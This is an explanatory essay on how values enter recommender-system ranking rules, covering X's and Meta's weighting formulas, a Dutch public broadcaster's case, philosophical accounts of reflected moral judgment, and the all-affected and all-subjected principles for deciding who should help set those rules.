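# Involving affected users in deciding the values built into recommender systems

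## How do values get into a ranking algorithm, and who decides them now?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as posts, videos, news stories, songs or products. On a social platform, it produces the feed, the list of posts people see when they open the app. Facebook ranks a separate feed for each of more than two billion people, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, its public account of how it orders posts. Most people have more posts waiting than they could get through in one sitting, so the order largely determines what they see.

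The ranking rule is the formula, weights and exceptions behind that order. Whoever writes it has to decide why one post deserves a higher place than another. The reason might be that people comment on it, that it is accurate, that it keeps an argument civil, or that it gives an unknown creator a chance. Choosing among such reasons is a question of value, a word that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses to mean "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Companies currently make most of these choices. The alternative is participation, which means any arrangement that gives affected people (users and creators, but also people who never open the app) a part in deciding the ranking rule, from a consultation to the final say. Such an arrangement has to apply to specific choices, so designing one requires knowing where in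 the software people make them.

### How a feed is made

Large recommender systems mostly follow the same stages, which Stray and colleagues, including co-authors from Meta, Google and Spotify, describe. First, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude search then cuts the remaining pool, which can hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. For each candidate, a ranking model predicts how the user would react, and a formula combines the predictions into a single score. A final step compares the top items with one another to avoid, for example, showing five posts from the same page in a row.

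Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed one post through the code that X (formerly Twitter) released in 2025. The code collects about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers, and drops any older than 48 hours. A model predicts fifteen kinds of reaction to each post, and the code weights these predictions and adds them up. Multipliers then adjust the total. By default, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from outside the viewer's network and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56 per cent of its score.

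X has since rebuilt the predicting part. In the description that X attached to its May 2026 code, a neural network derived from the company's language model, Grok, takes a person's history of likes, replies and shares as its input and replaces most of the older rules of thumb. The company writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The scoring step kept its old form:

score = (weight of reaction 1 × its predicted probability) + (weight of reaction 2 × its predicted probability) + …

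Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Facebook's feed works in broadly the same way and uses more than 100 prediction models. Most of the predictions Meta lists are about behaviour, such as whether someone will comment or how long they will watch. At least one is about an opinion, namely whether the person would call the post "worth your time" in a survey.

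Clicks, comments, shares and viewing time are collectively called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that people *think* correlates with value to somebody, which leaves open how strong the correlation is. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on authenticity and filtering, quotes the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray as saying that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Surveys, demotions and quality signals also affect the ranking score.

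Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company usually runs an A/B test, in which it shows the new ranking to one group of users and the old one to another, then compares what the two groups do.

### One reader, two posts

Suppose a feed has room at the top for one of two posts. Post A is an angry political post. Post B explains a local matter, say a change to the bus routes. The ranking model has predicted how likely the reader is to comment on each, to like it, and to tell a survey that it was worth their time. (The numbers are invented.)

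| | Comment | Like | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 10, 1, 0 | Score with weights 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (angry political post) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Post B (local explainer) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 1.32 |

With weights of 10 for a comment, 1 for a like and 0 for the survey answer, post A (the angry post) scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.20 = 1.05 and post B (the explainer) scores 0.28, so the angry post ranks first. If the weights change to 2, 1 and 2 while the reader, the posts and the predictions stay the same, post A scores 0.65 and post B scores 1.32, so the explainer ranks first.

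Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, also distinguish forecasting a reaction from setting its worth, which they call "a judgment made by the platform". Engineers can check a forecast against what the person did, but no such check can establish that a comment is worth ten likes. A company can test which weights bring people back to the app most often, but by then it has already decided that return visits are what counts.

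Real weights are at least as lopsided as the invented ones. According to Li and Gao, X gave a reply 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5 in 2023, which would have put post A ahead by 1.375 to 0.31. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. A Russian news report on that release, Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), says that copying a post's link now counts forty times as much as liking it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after the 2023 release, notes that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already updated its file once.

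The choice of which reactions to count can matter more than the weights. Without the survey column, post B ranks first only if a like counts for more than about two and two-thirds comments, which is far from any weighting X has used. Whoever left the survey out has therefore largely decided which post ranks first before anyone debates the weights.

Adding up the terms in the formula is also a value judgment, because it lets a post with no prospect of a reply climb on likes alone. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking and ran it in a simulation based on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. A different formula, which held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations, narrowed the gap without lowering total engagement.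 Li and Gao reason that replies take effort and so signal thought. In their data, replies did make up a smaller share of the engagement on low-credibility posts (33.0 per cent, against 46.4 per cent for high-credibility posts with the same total). But replies can also be angry, as post A shows, so the new formula might improve accuracy without improving civility. The simulation also can't show how writers would adapt to it.

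### Values, norms and requirements

A value is something people hold to be important, such as civility. A norm is a rule of conduct or design that follows from a value, such as a ban on promoting content because it angers people. A technical requirement is an instruction precise enough for an engineer to implement and test, such as "lower the comment weight from 10 to 2" or "halve the score of any post that the hostility classifier rates above 0.8".

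People can agree on the value and the norm but disagree about the requirement, because each candidate has different flaws. Giving comments less weight also demotes a friendly, busy thread about a school closure. A hostility classifier makes mistakes, which may affect some groups more than others. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that such classifiers misread some remarks in race- and gender-biased ways. Outsiders also can't reliably infer the value from the requirement. Many systems re-rank their results for variety. A music service may do so to give lesser-known artists more exposure, but according to the 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, industry has studied diversity mostly because it tends to raise satisfaction and engagement.

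Some values get into a ranking algorithm without anyone having stated them. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023), in *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, argue that designers' declared ethics leave out much of what makes a system favour one thing over another. Engineering habits, optimisation targets and evaluation procedures also have a large influence, as does the way a system and its users adapt to each other after launch. If they are right, a company's published principles are a poor guide to its ranking rule, and people who want a say in the rule need to look at six other, more mundane places.

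Values enter most obviously through the choice of goal. Facebook says it aims to show people posts they find valuable, while a public broadcaster may want an informed public. Someone then picks a measure to stand in for the goal, and that measure can treat people unequally. In an example from Stray and colleagues, a system that measures satisfaction by time spent on a page will overestimate how satisfied older people are if they read more slowly. Values also enter through the weights, which are set next, as in the two-post example.

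Demotions and exceptions get less attention than weights but can affect ranking more. Bekavac and Mayer found that in 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of authors with the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applied those boosts, although the checkmark remained an input to the ranking model. The 2025 code also had a place for labels from Grok, such as "slop" and "low quality", and filters that could remove posts flagged as spam or violent, but it didn't define these terms. Grok assigned the labels and the code only received them, so a person who wanted to dispute what counts as low quality would have found no rule to dispute. X disclosed more in August 2026, when its release included the filter system for problematic content, Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. Meta deliberately gives few details of how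 it spots problematic posts, on the ground that bad actors would use them. That is a fair reason, but it also limits how openly any group of users could write such rules.

The default setting determines what people see if they never change it. Facebook's home screen shows the ranked feed, while the newest-first view is in a separate tab. The last choice is the measure of success used to decide whether to keep a change after a trial, which can quietly override the other choices. A team may set out to promote informative posts, but it will put daily visits first if it must drop any change that lowers them.

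### From a named problem to a changed feed

In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues examined a range of cases from the preceding decade in which companies, including Facebook, Twitter and Spotify, added a new value to a system that was already running. They found much the same three steps in each case. Designers identify an outcome they want more or less of, choose a way to measure it, and adjust the ranking until the measure changes.

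Clickbait is a good example of these steps. Early systems ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Designers noticed and named the problem. They first tried simple measures, such as how long a person stayed on the page before returning to the feed, and later paid people to label examples and trained classifiers on the labels. They could then add the measure to the model's training objective, favor product changes that improved it, or move flagged items down as the feed was assembled.

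This worked for a number of problems. The paper objects that the approach is reactive, handling problems one at a time and often after they have spread, and that fixing one problem can cause another. For example, optimising for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but encourage compulsive use. The first step is also the narrowest, because designers act on the problems they can see, which favours problems that affect them and their friends, as well as their own moral views. The paper found that users had seldom been involved.

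A publicly funded body might do better, since it doesn't need to maximise profit. In *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten studied NPO, which oversees Dutch public broadcasting, in about 2019, while it was redesigning the recommender on its streaming site. They sat in on meetings, read project documents and interviewed staff and viewers. The project's dominant value was "pluriformity", roughly a spread of views, and the team spent much of its meeting time discussing what the word meant for a recommender.

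The live system weighted five factors: novelty, click-through rate, personalisation, the fraction of a programme that people watched, and "public values". The last came from viewers' ratings of programmes on eight values, including pluriformity. The development team did not know how to turn pluriformity into code and did not regard doing so as its job. Others on the project could not define it precisely enough to implement, partly because they knew too little programming to see what the developers needed. Most of the viewers interviewed had at best a vague idea of what pluriformity was.

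Nobody at NPO seems to have opposed the value, but nobody was responsible for turning it from a norm into a requirement. The study is small and covers a single organisation, and the stakes were modest because most recommendations on the site were still chosen by hand. Still, it suggests that a group of citizens could agree on a value, hand it over in good faith and see nothing change. NPO was already asking viewers to rate it on eight public values, including pluriformity, but viewers who barely knew the word are unlikely to have argued for its place on the list.

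### Users as test subjects

The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues describes routine development through the example of how a company might make a news recommender more politically diverse. Staff research what could go wrong, choose or build a metric, compare designs, and implement one. They test it on stored data, then on small groups of users, and make the case for it inside the company. If it ships, they set limits, called guardrails, on how far later changes may lower the diversity metric, and they keep monitoring the results. The guardrails matter because these systems keep changing. Meta writes in *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, that its models and their inputs "change frequently".

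Users participate throughout this cycle in user studies, A/B tests and follow-up surveys, but others generally make the decisions. Product teams typically choose the metric, though a few experiments have used co-design. If diversity rises and engagement falls, "negotiation among internal stakeholders" settles whether the trade-off is worth it. The choice of diversity as the value to pursue comes before the cycle starts, and the account assumes that someone has already made it. This account is a composite drawn from practitioners' experience, and it notes that little public documentation exists of how companies carry out this process.

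*Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with ten people who built the recommender for a Chinese platform for restaurants and other local services, and twenty people who used it. The builders tested each new model on past data only to decide whether to give it a live trial, then used click-through and purchase rates from the trial to decide whether to ship it. They also wanted recommendations to be diverse and novel. They had workable rules for diversity, such as including at least three categories in the top ten items, but they had no convincing measure of novelty and had put off working on it directly. Users did not separate the two. They wanted "something different", many were bored with what they got, and a wider spread of categories did not necessarily satisfy them. Twenty users of one app cannot represent users in general, but it is plausible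 that builders give less weight to a value they cannot measure than to purchase rates.

Companies have made some progress since then. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks a random sample of viewers, in the video feed, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Their answers train a small model to predict how other viewers would respond, and the final ranking formula uses these predictions. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the new model. In A/B tests on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent.

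That measure is better than watch time because it rests on what people say about a video, and they may well watch things they think little of. But Meta still defined it, choosing to ask about interests rather than whether the video was truthful or whether the viewer was glad to have spent the time. Meta also reduced the five-point answers to two categories, decided how much a good prediction boosts a video, and judged the project by retention, its top-tier metric. Satisfaction and retention both rose in the test, so it doesn't show what Meta would do if one rose and the other fell.

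X has been more open about how its ranking works. It released its ranking code and weights in August 2026, and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) quoted the hope that code submitted by outsiders might make the algorithm "not just visible to the public, but also, like, by the public". One Slashdot reader argued, in effect, that open code normally gives people power because they can copy it and run their own version, but that a copy of X's ranking code is useless without X's users and their posts. Another replied that X had said it would consider code from outsiders. X still decides whether to adopt any change they propose.

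The law changes little about this, even in the European Union. The Digital Services Act, as Bekavac and Mayer summarise it, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, and must give vetted researchers access to data they need to study systemic risks. A user in Vienna is therefore entitled to learn roughly why post A came first and to switch to a feed without profiling, but these rights do not let the user change how much a comment counts in the ranking.

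## What does reflected moral judgment require, and how can a feed affect it?

Suppose the user in Vienna could help decide how much a comment counts. Her answer would be a moral judgment, because it would affect whether the angry post or the bus-route explainer deserves to appear first in other people's feeds. Her judgment would carry more weight if she had checked the facts and heard opposing arguments, and less if she had just spent an hour reading angry posts. A reflected moral judgment is one that a person holds after weighing the relevant facts, reasons and opposing views in favourable conditions. Philosophers disagree about which conditions are favourable, particularly about whether other people must be involved.

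### Judgments made in good conditions

The American political philosopher John Rawls first described the conditions for reflected moral judgment as a series of tests in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which begins with the person judging. A competent moral judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, be willing to reconsider when discussion brings up new reasons, and try to allow for personal bias. The judge also needs "sympathetic knowledge", an understanding, from experience or imagination, of what each competing interest means to the people who have it.

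Competent people sometimes judge badly, so Rawls adds seven conditions for the judgment itself. The judge must be safe from its consequences and must not stand to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests. The judge must have investigated the facts carefully and given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. The judge must also feel certain, and other competent judges must reach the same judgment in similar cases. Finally, the judge must not have derived the judgment from an ethical principle, since Rawls wants to use such judgments to test principles.

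Few opinions about ranking would meet the requirements of reflected moral judgment. A creator whose income depends on comments stands to gain from a high comment weight, which counts against that creator's judgment. But the creator also knows first-hand what losing an audience is like, and so has some relevant competence. The people a ranking rule affects most are often well informed about one interest but far from neutral about it.

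Rawls (1999) asks for less in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He counts judgments as considered when the usual excuses for error don't apply, so we can set aside those we make with hesitation, while upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry reports that the philosopher Joseph Raz objects to excluding hesitant judgments, because low confidence makes a judgment likely to be abandoned later but is no reason to exclude it at the start. The entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. If they discard that judgment, they have less to reflect on.

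The next step is to compare these judgments with general principles and revise whichever seems weaker, until they agree. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. A user might judge that the angry post should not come first and adopt the norm "do not promote content because it angers people". Then she sees a furious post from tenants whose landlord has left them without heating, and thinks it belongs at the top. She can narrow the norm, perhaps to cover only posts that stir up anger to get attention, or she can change her mind about where the tenants' post belongs.

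If a person considers only principles close to what she already believes, she will mostly make her existing opinions more consistent. The kind of equilibrium that interests Rawls requires her to consider every principle she might plausibly accept, with the arguments for each, and this could change her views radically. He doubts that anyone can do this completely. He also raises the possibility that her conclusions will depend on the judgments she starts from or the course her reflection takes.

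Daniels (2010), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, argues that judgments and principles are not enough, because the judgments would then be the only support for the principles. Daniels adds a third set of beliefs, background theories on questions such as what a person is or what morality does for a society. These theories need some support of their own, or agreement with them proves little.

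A feed can weaken that check. Suppose a user's feed is full of quarrels, and she has concluded from it both that a particular angry post does harm and that most people are too hot-headed to discuss politics. Her general theory seems to confirm her judgment of the post, but both come from the same unrepresentative sample. Daniels had in mind beliefs that depend on one another logically, but beliefs that share a source can give the same false reassurance.

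### Can one person reflect well enough alone?

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls supposes that everyone has "the whole form of a moral conception". For the purposes of the book, then, only the reader's and the author's views count, and "the opinions of others are used only to clear our own heads." On this view, a person could reflect adequately alone, given a good enough supply of opposing arguments.

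Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this reading of Rawls is too solitary. Elsewhere in the book, Rawls describes justification as argument addressed to people who disagree with us, starting from what both sides accept. Cunningham adds that the range of views to consider is too wide for almost any individual, so people have to share the work. The remark about clearing our own heads is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's interpretation, but the point about range holds whatever Rawls meant. Daniels (2003), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, allows people to seek equilibrium either alone or in dialogue.

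The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that moral reflection requires discussion with others rather than solitary thought. In *Discourse Ethics* (1983), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse, meaning an argument about what to do in which only reasons count. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs, and no one may use coercion to stop them. Habermas insists that the argument take place between real people, because someone who only imagines the others' replies may get their needs wrong. He accepts that actual discussions fall short of these rules, but thinks people presuppose them whenever they argue seriously.

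Rawls and Habermas disagree partly because they address different questions. Rawls's conditions help to decide when to trust a person's judgment, while Habermas's help to decide when a norm may bind the people who live under it. A user could meet all of Rawls's conditions and still have no authority to set the comment weight for her neighbours. A feed that delivered good arguments from all sides would be enough for Rawls's solitary reader, but Habermas would also want the people making those arguments to be able to reply.

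Neither account deals much with whether people act on their conclusions. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) draws on Raz for an account of autonomy with two requirements. A person must be able to act for normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of the act, rather than falsehoods or passing impulses. Those reasons must also fit her wider commitments and plans, which she is free to revise. Graff's example is Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A concert may be a good reason to go out on any one evening, but if she acts on the most tempting reason every evening, she never learns French and is less autonomous in how she spends her time.

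### Six conditions

The list below combines these philosophers' accounts, though none of them gives the whole list. Some entries have firmer support than others. The condition on attention relies mainly on Schuster and Lazar (2024), who argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that people can have duties to notice things as well as duties to act.

| Condition | Where the support comes from |
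|---|---|
| Attention to what matters morally | Schuster and Lazar; Rawls's sympathetic knowledge |
| Adequate information and range of views | Rawls on careful inquiry and on considering rival principles; Daniels on background theories |
| A fairly accurate sense of what others think | Indirect: Rawls on what interests mean to those who have them; Habermas on norms that all could accept |
| Time and freedom from pressure | Rawls on fear, upset and personal gain; Habermas on coercion |
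| Exchange of reasons with people who disagree | Habermas; Rawls as Cunningham reads him |
| Ability to revise one's view and act on one's own reasons | Rawls on revision; Graff on autonomy |

A ranking rule affects attention most directly, because people are most likely to notice whatever comes first. In an example from Schuster and Lazar, a user who clicks on celebrity gossip more readily than on a depressed friend's posts about her divorce will be shown more gossip. The same software could pick out the friend's posts from hundreds of others if it ranked by something other than how likely the user is to click.

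The range of views a reader sees depends partly on stages before the ranking. An age limit on posts, like the one in X's 2025 code, excludes a careful investigation from last month, however relevant it is. The final step, which compares the top items, could vary them by viewpoint. If it varies them only by topic, the reader may see only one opinion on each topic.

A sense of what others think is the requirement with the weakest support in the texts, since no one lists it as a condition. Still, a person can hardly judge whether a norm would be acceptable to everyone if she is badly wrong about what they want. If 90 residents of a town mildly favour a new bus route and post about it once each, while 10 are furious about it and post nine times each, half the posts are furious. If the ranking rule also gives a furious post three times as many views as a mild one, a tenth of the town accounts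 for three-quarters of what people see. Limiting posts per author would correct much of this distortion, as would showing the result of a proper survey beside the posts.

A rule that rewards quick reactions gives people less time and calm for moral judgment, since they often react before they have thought. Some systems may also be able to detect when a person is least calm. Graff cites a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, that described how the company could work out from live activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. A company could use the same signals to hold back provocative posts at such moments, but a rule that counted only engagement would probably not do so.

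People can exchange reasons only if their replies reach each other. X's ranking gives replies a high weight, which promotes posts that provoke them, but it also discounts replies from strangers, which makes those replies harder to find. The discount may also spare people a good deal of abuse, so removing it would not obviously improve the discussion.

Recommender systems can make it harder for people to revise their views because they base predictions on past behaviour. If someone stops supporting a political cause after years of clicking on content in its favour, her feed may keep showing her the old arguments. Giving her recent survey answers more weight than her old clicks would help the feed reflect her current views. Giving unfamiliar items some chance of appearing would provide new material for reconsidering those views.

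These conditions can conflict. Posts from hostile opponents widen the range of views a reader sees, but they may leave the reader too upset to weigh any of them.

### Does relying on a feed weaken moral attention?

Schuster and Lazar treat attention as a moral skill. People can attend to the wrong things, or attend to the right things too little, in the wrong way, or for the wrong reasons. A babysitter who stares at a phone all evening is negligent even if the child sleeps throughout. Attending well takes practice, much as a bicycle mechanic learns from whether the chain rubs after a repair. A friend, for example, learns from whether her concern comes across as support or intrusion. Tools shape this skill and can erode it, just as people who drive only automatic cars can forget how to change gear.

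They see two ways a feed can do harm. First, because the software selects posts for people, they get less practice at selecting and stop checking the results, much as drivers of partly automated cars tend to stop watching a system that usually works. Second, the feed can exploit moral feeling. Moralised posts draw strong reactions, so a rule that rewards reactions will favour them whether or not the subject deserves outrage.

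Schuster and Lazar concede that their evidence is indirect and correlational, and note that platforms had not given outside researchers the access they would need to gather better evidence. One objection is that newspapers, advertisers and politicians have always competed for attention. They answer that older media could reach millions of people or draw on intimate knowledge of one person, but hardly ever both. Another objection is that nobody attends as well as their account requires. They reply that even a limited skill is worth having, such as a parent's ability to notice what their own children need.

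The claim about misdirected attention is stronger than the claim about lost skill. If the most engaging posts are often not the most important ones, it follows, without any experiment, that ranking by engagement will often put the wrong posts first. The claim about lost skill rests largely on a loose comparison with automatic cars. Someone driving an automatic never changes gear, but someone scrolling through a feed decides hundreds of times whether to stop or move on, and so is still practising the skill, though perhaps badly. Researchers would have to measure whether the habit carries over to life away from the screen.

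Schuster and Lazar's argument also implies a limit on what participation could achieve. They hold that even a feed that always chose the right things would fall short, because a person who reads a friend's posts only when the software shows them is not attending to the friend out of friendship. If she uses the feed because she cares about the friend, she will notice when the posts stop. Letting users write the ranking rule together would not restore this kind of attention, since the software would still select the posts. But it might help with another of their objections, that current systems give people no reasons they could examine and adopt. If users had argued over a rule and published the result, anyone could at least examine the reasons for the weights, though not the reasons for each prediction.

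### Influence without a manipulator

Critics often describe the influence of feeds as manipulation. Graff thinks the charge is hard to prove, because standard accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to have a certain intention or attitude. Perhaps no employee intended or even foresaw the effect, and attributing intentions to a company or an algorithm is controversial.

In Graff's main example, Alice scrolls past photographs of her friends at parties on an invented site called Sharely, begins to feel that her own life is dull, and clicks on an advertisement for concert tickets. The site's algorithm has learned that users like her respond to such advertisements in the evening, after seeing photographs like these. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at that moment, her state of mind would have been the same, but Brandon would have done nothing wrong. Graff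 therefore proposes that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain. Similarly, exposing people to asbestos is wrong whether or not a particular person falls ill.

An honest label would help a little. If Sharely told Alice that her activity suggested an interest in livelier evenings, she could ask herself whether that was true. But the advertisement would still reach her when the reasons to go out seemed strongest, and she would again choose going out over her French.

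Focusing on risk rather than intention suits ranking rules well, since their weights have effects that nobody chose post by post. The comparison with asbestos is weaker, because doctors know that asbestos causes cancer, whereas Graff offers the cases mainly as illustrations and describes the findings on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive. The philosophers Nys and Engelen object that people often act on stray moods even without a feed. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that algorithms can target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life does not. The dispute then depends on how much risk feeds add, which the argument alone cannot establish.

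The requirement that reasons fit a person's plans also has to be applied carefully. Learning French may have been a poor plan for Alice, and a run of good concerts may be how she finds that out. Graff allows people to revise their commitments, so drift harms Alice only if she would not endorse it on reflection, and nobody can tell from her clicks whether she would.

### Do predictions make people more alike?

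King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, finds a problem in the act of prediction. King imagines a man who wants to do something outdoors on a sunny Saturday and would be happy with either water skiing or a hike. If a friend suggests skiing, he agrees and from then on wants specifically to ski, so a later offer of a hike disappoints him. If the friend had suggested the hike first, he would have been just as pleased.

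A recommender that made the first suggestion would record a success even though it had treated his wish as more definite than it was, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Many recommenders also use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar past ratings. When someone's aims are still open, the recommender is therefore likely to suggest whatever similar people chose. If the person accepts the suggestion, the prediction has helped bring about the choice it predicted.

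The same could happen with moral aims. Someone who vaguely wants to do something about injustice may adopt the cause that people like her already support, without comparing it with any other. An A/B test would count her clicks in the new version's favour.

King presents this as a proof of concept, built around an imagined assistant that picks one default at a time. A feed that shows many items leaves more room for choice, as King implies in a remark about offering lists, but an app that plays one video after another works much like the assistant. The argument also doesn't show that everyone will become alike. Because the software compares people with others who resemble them, users could become more alike within groups while the groups become less alike. Systems that rely only on a person's own history avoid King's objection, but they risk tying people to their past choices.

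King's second complaint, which does not depend on conformity, is that software wrongs people by treating them as members of a type. In one of the paper's stories, an administrator gives a student a job selling university merchandise because he assumes that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention. She would have chosen the job herself, for other reasons, but King thinks the administrator has still wronged her slightly, and that software repeats this wrong on a vast scale. The complaint is more plausible when software predicts what someone cares about morally than when it recommends a song or a film, where many people will find it too strict.

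### Learning about oneself from a feed

*Recommended Selves* is more positive about recommendation. It describes authenticity as understanding oneself and acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. The second part, an idea it takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is one that current systems handle badly because behaviour is poor evidence of what people endorse. Someone who spends twelve seconds on a video may enjoy such videos, hate them, or have looked away to talk to their spouse.

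A feed can help people understand themselves in ways that friends and family don't. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms settle what is in our minds, since making up our minds is our own job. But House treated the recommendations as raising a question, which she then answered herself.

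A more serious danger is that people guess wrongly why they are seeing something. *Recommended Selves* gives the hypothetical example of Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her relatives. But the software was responding mainly to her neighbourhood. If she had known that, she might not have pulled away from her family.

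House learned something from a prediction based on people who resemble her, the kind of comparison that King distrusts. The effect seems to depend on whether the person notices the comparison and thinks about it. King's man with a free Saturday just goes along with the suggestion. More control is therefore not always better for reflection, since a listener who specified all her music in advance might never have come across that playlist.

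### Every feed selects

A general reply to these criticisms is that no feed is neutral. A newest-first feed favours people who post often and are awake when the reader is. A random feed would bury news of the friend's divorce under trivia. Schuster and Lazar themselves call recommender systems necessary for effective agency in a world with so much information, and King grants that they meet real needs.

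Reflection also depends on which ideas other people have selected. Rawls wanted people to consider every plausible principle, but he settled for the ones handed down by the tradition of moral philosophy, along with any others that occurred to him. People had already shaped that tradition by deciding which books to keep, print and teach.

This reply defeats the demand for a feed that leaves people's judgment untouched, but some feeds are still better than others. A reading list from a teacher who wants students to meet the best arguments against their own views is better to think with than one from a bookseller with stock to clear. The six conditions allow a similar comparison between ranking rules. For example, if the bus routes matter more to the reader's neighbours than the quarrel does, the comment-heavy weights that put the angry post first do worse on attention than the weights that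 put the explainer first.

The user in Vienna would have to make that comparison using facts, examples and impressions of other people that her feed's earlier selections had given her. She can't set all of these aside, but she can vary them. For instance, she could spend a week with the feed that does not rely on profiling, then discuss both versions with people whose feeds are very different from hers.

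## Who is affected, and why should they decide?

The user in Vienna is only one of the people affected by how much a comment counts. Others write the posts she reads or appear in them, and some have never opened the app. Proposals for more ethical recommender systems often overlook these other people. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed the literature in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* and found that user-centred remedies, such as adjustable filters, ignored the interests of everyone except the person receiving the recommendations.

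### The people a ranking rule touches

Users bear the most obvious effects. A company running an A/B test may give some of them a worse feed for weeks without telling them. Milano and colleagues count this as exposing people to a risk and, like Graff, think such exposure can be wrong even if no harm follows.

Creators depend on ranking for their audience. In 2016, Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers, and news outlets lost much of their visibility. Aytac cites this change in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* and notes that Facebook and Google supplied about 70 per cent of news websites' external traffic in 2017. Many users may have preferred the new feed, but the outlets had few other ways to reach readers.

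Ranking can also harm the people whom the ranked items are about. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, found that a Google search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to recover debts, although he had settled the matter years before. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people may ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name.

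Recommender systems can also affect people who don't use them. In January 2018 Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near a busy bridge to New York, closed about 60 side streets to outside drivers at rush hour because navigation apps were sending bridge traffic down them. Residents had queues of cars outside their houses whether or not they used the apps.

Who is affected depends on the product. *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems* (Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues, 2023) points out that a music service affects musicians and a news service affects media organisations.

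### Affected by a rule, or subject to it?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) credits the modern version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments in 1970. Some theorists now extend it to companies. The principle is appealing because, as *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) observes, people without a say in decisions that significantly affect them are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

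The principle is hard to apply. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether it covers every interest or only important ones, and whether it includes everyone a decision might affect or only those it actually affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin gave the broadest answer in 2007. Because nobody can tell whom a decision will actually affect until it is made, he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

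Arrhenius adds in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that people should have more influence the more they have at stake. Suppose 2,000 drivers each save a few minutes by cutting through a street where 100 people live. If everyone has one vote, the drivers win easily. For the residents to win, each of their votes would have to count more than twenty times as much as a driver's. Someone would have to set that multiplier, which is as much a value judgment as the weight a recommender gives to a comment. Arrhenius also excludes some interests. A person may be miserable because his neighbours read lewd books, but that gives him no say over what they read. Similarly, a user who hates that other people enjoy celebrity gossip has no claim to have it removed from their feeds.

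The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those who are subject to a rule. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, says subjection can mean being forced to act by threats of penalties or being given authoritative commands. A platform's terms of service fit either meaning reasonably well, since account holders must follow them or risk suspension. But a ranking rule doesn't require anyone to do anything, and publishers could post as freely after Facebook's 2016 change as before it, although fewer people saw their posts. A strict reading of the principle might therefore give nobody a vote on the comment weight. A looser reading would include creators, who have to adapt to the ranking or lose their audience, but would still leave out Costeja González and the residents of Leonia.

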